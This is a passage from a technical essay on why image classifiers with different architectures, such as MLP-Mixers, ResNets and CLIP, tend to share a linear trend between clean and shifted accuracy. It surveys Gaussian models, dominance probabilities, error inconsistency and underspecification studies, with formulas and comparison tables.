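A version that needs less compute could use existing weights. Google's ImageNet-21k Mixers still have their original outputs, which include ImageNet's classes. Researchers could keep only the scores for those classes and do the same with a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k. However, ImageNet-21k contains ImageNet's training images, so this test would show less about web data than training on captions would.

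## Theories of why different architectures share a line

Two networks have learned the same solution if they give the same answer for every possible image. A Mixer's weak prior would have led to a qualitatively different solution if the Mixer reliably got some kinds of image right that a ResNet gets wrong, and vice versa, because the two rely on different features. Effective robustness depends only on average clean accuracy and average shifted accuracy, so we can see such a difference in it only when the shift lowers one network's accuracy more than the other's.

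### Scrambled images and the difference in priors

An experiment with scrambled images showed that Mixers and ResNets have different priors. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained both networks on JFT-300M and measured accuracy with a linear classifier fitted to five labelled ImageNet images per class. Permuting all the pixels reduced the Mixer's accuracy much less than the ResNet's, and shuffling only the patches and the pixels within them did not affect the Mixer's accuracy.

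The last result follows from the Mixer's equations. Suppose a matrix P reorders the patches, so that the table X becomes PX. Replacing W₁ with W₁Pᵀ and W₂ with PW₂ then produces the same table as before with its rows in the new order, and the final average does not depend on row order. Reordering the patch projection's weights similarly compensates for a permutation within patches. Random initial weights are equally likely in either order, so shuffling does not make the images harder for the Mixer to learn from.

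A ResNet can't adjust like this, because its filters combine neighbouring pixels and shuffling changes which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling all the pixels also hurts the Mixer, because each patch then contains pixels from all over the image, but the network still applies the same projection and channel-mixing weights to every patch.

This experiment shows which images each network can learn from easily, but the two networks may still learn similar things from intact photographs, where a Mixer may learn much of the structure that convolution builds in.

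### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical model in which very different classifiers share a line. It has two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = 1, and each image is a list x of d numbers. The numbers scatter around a mean that depends on the class:

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\; \sigma^2 I_d).$$

The shift changes the mean and the amount of noise:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma .$$

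Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers, and Δ is a random vector of length one. The shift rescales the difference between the classes, moves it in a random direction and changes the noise.

A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θᵀx. For an image with label y, the product yθᵀx has mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, and the answer is correct when the product is positive. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, clean accuracy is

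$$\text{clean} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}\right).$$

Replacing μ and σ with their shifted values and applying the inverse of Φ, which is the probit scale, gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|} .$$

The first term is a straight line whose slope, α/γ, depends on the shift but not on the classifier. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, the line predicts 69% shifted accuracy for a classifier with 76% clean accuracy, and 82% for one with 90%.

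The second term is the classifier's distance from the line. It is proportional to the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ, and in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. Miller and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}} .$$

For d = 100,000 and β = γσ, the 95% bound is 0.0086 on the probit scale, or about a third of a percentage point of accuracy. For 1,000 classifiers at once, the bound rises to 0.0146, or less than 0.6 points.

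The proof covers only linear classifiers, but in a simulation of the model, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests also followed the line. In this setting, a prior influences which θ training finds. A better or worse θ moves the classifier up or down the line, but not off it.

The model also shows that classifiers on the same line can have very different solutions. Suppose that the first and second halves of the inputs are equally informative, and that one classifier uses only the first half and another only the second. They have the same clean accuracy and almost the same shifted accuracy, but their errors are independent because the noise in the two halves is independent. If both are 76% accurate, exactly one of them is right on 36% of the images.

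### Priors that would break the model

The result requires θ to be independent of Δ. In the model, this holds for any classifier trained only on the original data, because Δ is random. Real shifts are less arbitrary. For example, the shift from photographs to black-and-white sketches always removes colour and most texture. A prior could move a network off the line by making it especially sensitive or insensitive to what the shift changes. A network that ignored colour might be above the line on sketches, and one that favoured texture might be below it.

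A weak prior is not enough to produce this effect. A Mixer would stay near the line if its freedom led it to rely on a wider range of features, with no tendency towards those that the shift removes. Moving objects to unusual positions might affect Mixers in particular, because their token-mixing weights are specific to locations. None of the five ImageNet test sets isolates this change, and training on random crops may already make Mixers less sensitive to it.

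*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a small example of a prior that matches one shift but not another. The task is to predict a quantity that depends only on a point's distance from the origin. A group of networks built to ignore rotation was as accurate at unseen angles (error 0.046) as at familiar ones (0.049). At unseen distances, its error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks. The ordinary networks' predictions at those distances were all wrong but close to one another, because networks of this type extrapolate in the same direction outside the training range.

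Miller and colleagues describe three changes to their model that break the linear trend. One is to choose the shift Δ with knowledge of a particular classifier, as an adversarial attack does. In a simulation, even a shift of length 0.03 aimed at one classifier made the trend much less regular.

Another way to raise classifiers above the line is to add training data that contains information about Δ. Adding 50 or 100 examples from a related distribution raised accuracy on shifted data and lowered it on clean data, which put the classifiers above the original line. This resembles the effect of web images on CLIP. It is also consistent with another result from the study, in which networks trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning followed a different line, closer to equal accuracy on the original and replacement test sets.

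The third change concerns noise, and here a prior can help without any information about the shift. If the original inputs vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix Σ, then adding equal noise of variance τ² in every direction gives

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted})} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2\|\theta\|^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}} .$$

The ratio now depends on θ. For example, two classifiers could both have 76% clean accuracy, one relying on a direction with variance 1 and the other on a direction with variance 0.1. Noise of variance 0.5 would lower their accuracies to 72% and 61%, respectively. In the simulations, classifiers trained with a stronger penalty on the squared length of θ did best under such noise.

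In photographs, fine detail varies much less than broad areas of light and dark, so a network that depends on fine detail is more vulnerable to noise. This may explain why architecture and training recipe matter more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNetV2, and why larger patches helped Chen and colleagues' Mixers on ImageNet-C.

### Similar mistakes as an explanation

The Gaussian model makes strong assumptions about the data. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, instead start from the observation that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. They measure the dominance probability, the chance that the less accurate of two models correctly classifies an image that the more accurate one gets wrong. If this probability is zero for every pair, each model correctly classifies every image that the weaker models do, and Mania and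 Sra call the models ordered.

Consider three ordered models A, B and C with 60%, 70% and 80% clean accuracy. B and C both classify 10% of the images correctly that A gets wrong, and C alone classifies another 10% correctly. Let p₂₃ and p₃ be these two shares, and let q₂₃ and q₃ be the corresponding shares of the shifted test set. If the models are still ordered after the shift, B's distance from the line through A and C is

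$$\frac{|p_{23}\,q_3 - p_3\,q_{23}|}{p_{23}+p_3} .$$

The distance is zero if the shift multiplies both shares by the same factor. If it multiplies one by 0.8 and the other by 1.2, B is 2 points from the line. The models therefore stay close to a line as long as the shift doesn't change the relative sizes of these groups of images much.

The argument requires the models to be similar. Mania and Sra construct an example in which three models with the same clean accuracies make independent mistakes. A shift that is, by their measure, no larger than the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 gives the models 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% accuracy. The middle model falls below the weakest and is 16.3 points from the line through the other two. For ordered models, the distance could be at most 5.5 points.

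Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. Every dominance probability was below 9%, and 76% were below 5%. The shares of images also changed little enough between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 for the theory to guarantee a rough line. This guarantee is looser than the real pattern, so similar mistakes can explain why there is a trend but not why it is so precise. With dominance probabilities up to 5%, the guarantee allows a model with 70% accuracy to be up to 4.2 points from the best line through itself and models with 60% and 80% accuracy. The largest distance among the real models was about 1 point on the probit fit.

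By this account, a model can leave the line if its answers are unlike those of earlier models, or if it does well on images that the shift makes more common, perhaps because of different training data. Mania and Sra guess that CLIP is unlike earlier models. They leave open whether ordinary models are similar because of their training data, their architecture or something else, the question that matters for Mixers.

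Their conditions are sufficient for a line but not necessary. The two Gaussian classifiers that use different halves of the input share a line even though their dominance probability is 18%, twice the largest value among the ImageNet models. A Mixer on the same line as a ResNet might therefore make the same mistakes or quite different ones.

### Equal accuracy with different errors

An invented example shows why accuracy cannot settle the question. Two models classify ten photographs, then the same photographs with added fog. A tick marks a correct answer.

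| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, clean | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 80% |
| Model B, clean | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Model A, fog | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | – | 50% |
| Model B, fog | – | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |

Models A and B have the same effective robustness whatever baseline is used, but they never both classify the same foggy image correctly. An exact copy of A would also have the same effective robustness as A, so one has to compare answers image by image to distinguish the copy from B.

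In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) made this comparison for 82 models. They measured error inconsistency, the share of ImageNet validation images that exactly one of two models classifies correctly. Every pair included a ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment. The main analysis used only models with 74% to 78% clean accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would have little effect. The last column below gives the accuracy of the two models' combined predictions.

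| Network compared with the ResNet-50 | Main difference | Clean accuracy (%) | Error inconsistency (%) | Combined accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random initial weights | 76.2 | 8.5 | 77.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | architecture | 76.9 | 11.4 | 78.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | architecture | 74.6 | 14.7 | 78.9 |
| SimCLR, fine-tuned | training objective | 75.6 | 12.8 | 78.4 |
| ViT-S/16, ImageNet-21k | data and architecture | 77.9 | 12.5 | 79.7 |
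| CLIP-S, linear classifier | data and objective | 75.7 | 16.9 | 80.4 |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | data and objective | 76.6 | 21.4 | 83.2 |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | data and objective | 75.5 | 23.0 | 83.4 |

ALIGN is a Google model trained, like CLIP, on captioned web images. Its errors differ most from the ResNet-50's, 14.5 points more than a retrained ResNet-50's do. Changing the architecture to ViT-B/16 adds 6.2 points, the most of any architecture in the main analysis. Architecture therefore affects which images a network gets wrong, but changing both the data source and the training method affects it more. Even ALIGN's errors are far from independent of the ResNet-50's, since independent errors would give an inconsistency of about 37%.

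The data's share of the effect is hard to isolate because, as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note, changing the data often means changing the architecture, objective and settings too. The zero-shot models were also not trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP-S, whose linear classifier was trained on those labels, makes errors that diverge less. A larger dataset alone does not guarantee unusual errors, since those of ViT-S/16, which was pretrained on ImageNet-21k's labelled images, diverge less than those of ViT-B/16 trained without extra data.

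These figures also support Mania and Sra's guess about CLIP. When two models have nearly equal accuracies, the dominance probability is about half their error inconsistency. That is between 6% and 7% for ViT-B/16, which is within the range of Mania and Sra's 66 models, and about 11% for ALIGN and the zero-shot CLIP-L, which is outside it.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that a smaller CLIP model did better on man-made objects, while the ResNet-50 did better on animals and other natural subjects. Networks that differed only in architecture also had different strengths, but these did not correspond to particular classes.

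None of the 82 models is a Mixer. The released Mixer-B/16, with 76.4% clean accuracy, would fit the study's accuracy range, and adding it to the comparison would need no new training. An inconsistency well above the transformer's 14.7% would be evidence that the Mixer had learned a different solution, even if it were exactly on the line. ResNet-50 and the Mixer would both have been trained with RandAugment, so augmentation would be less of a confound than in most comparisons of released weights. Benz and colleagues found that images made to fool one Mixer usually fool another but seldom fool a ResNet, which suggests some difference between what the two architectures learn.

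### Different solutions from the same prior

If a Mixer and a ResNet give different answers, the difference is meaningful only if it exceeds the difference between two ResNets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may still behave differently on other data.

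The experiment used 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed, and 30 fine-tuned copies of a large BiT ResNet pretrained on JFT-300M. The corruptions in the table are at the highest severity.

| Test images | 50 ResNet-50s: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | 30 BiT networks: mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
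| pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50s' accuracies vary more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones, and clean accuracy barely predicts which will do best. A single Mixer could therefore lead by 2 or 3 points on one severe corruption just because of its random seed. Averages over all corruptions and severities are more reliable.

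One architecture and one training recipe can produce many distinct functions at almost the same point on the graph, as ObjectNet shows most clearly. The ResNet-50s' accuracies there have a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, but two of them give different answers for 51% of the images on average, compared with 16% on ImageNet. These percentages include images that both networks get wrong in different ways, which are common when accuracy is only 26%, so they don't measure error inconsistency.

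Large-scale pretraining reduced the disagreement but did not remove it. Two BiT networks gave different answers for 6% of the ImageNet images and 25% of the ObjectNet images, even though all 30 started fine-tuning from the same checkpoint. Networks from separate pretraining runs might have disagreed more.

If a weak prior leaves more of the solution to chance, Mixers trained with different seeds should disagree with one another more than ResNets do. This greater variety of solutions could exist even if the average Mixer were exactly on the line. D'Amour and colleagues did not test Mixers. A fair test would compare groups of Mixers and ResNets with similar clean accuracy, since less accurate networks have more room to disagree.

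### Networks that leave the line

Some networks deviate from the line without extra data, mainly under corruption. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues trained three convolutional designs on CIFAR-10 and pruned 50% to 95% of their weights. The designs shared a line for some corruptions but had separate lines for others. Without augmentation, the two designs that lack skip connections were more robust than the ResNet to several corruptions that affect medium and fine detail, but the differences between architectures shrank when augmentation was used.

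An architecture's prior can therefore affect robustness to corruption, but augmentation can hide much of the effect. If the same holds for Mixers, the architecture's effect may be harder to see in the released models, which were trained with strong augmentation, than in Mixers trained with only crops and flips.

Among networks pruned by selecting weights from the random initial network, those with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on images with Gaussian noise, the reverse of the usual relation.

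The study also looked for properties that predict accuracy under distribution shift better than clean accuracy does. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Most of an image's recognisable structure depends on the phases. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues gradually replaced the phases of one image with those of another and measured how abruptly each network's predictions changed.

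Among 33 CLIP models, the phase measure accounted for 93% of the variation in rescaled accuracy on ImageNet-R, while clean accuracy accounted for 31%. These models were all blends of three pretrained networks with their fine-tuned versions, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Among 33 other ImageNet networks, the phase measure accounted for 36% and clean accuracy for 60%. More abrupt changes went with lower shifted accuracy among the CLIP models but with higher shifted accuracy among the others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no single measure consistently explains robustness.

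Later work has also looked for signs of robustness inside the networks. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026), a score for the alignment of internal circuits had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 with accuracy on unfamiliar paintings, photographs and sketches, while standard measures of how similar networks' internal features are showed no clear relation to that accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues likewise found that a common measure of feature similarity was a poor guide to whether networks make the same errors. Similar internal features are therefore weak evidence that a Mixer and a ResNet have learned the same solution.

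*CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on shifts of gradually increasing strength, reports that architecture influences how much accuracy models lose when they have the same training data and similar size. However, a smaller loss does not necessarily mean higher effective robustness. In the benchmark's analysis of model size, larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher clean accuracy explained the improvement.

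In *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026) connect architecture with robustness through a network's weights. They prove, under several assumptions, that a network loses more accuracy under shift if its features are spread over more directions. They estimate that spread from statistics of the weights. Across 116 models for images, text and other data, the best single statistic had an average correlation of only 0.25 with the loss of accuracy. Choosing a statistic separately for each combination of architecture and training method raised the average to 0.82.

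Grouping by architecture alone gave 0.75, while grouping by training method alone gave 0.48. For vision transformers trained with labels, a higher value of the chosen statistic was associated with a larger loss. For convolutional networks, a higher value of a different statistic was associated with a smaller loss. Architecture strongly affects how robustness appears in the weights, but the networks may still give the same answers, since different sets of weights can represent the same function.

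The high correlations should also be treated with caution because Bae and colleagues chose the best statistic for each group, and each group contains only 5 to 16 models. For both convolutional networks and vision transformers trained with labels, parameter count predicted the loss at least as well as the chosen statistic. The groups include no Mixers, and the results for transformers or ResNets may not apply to them because the useful statistic and its direction vary by architecture.
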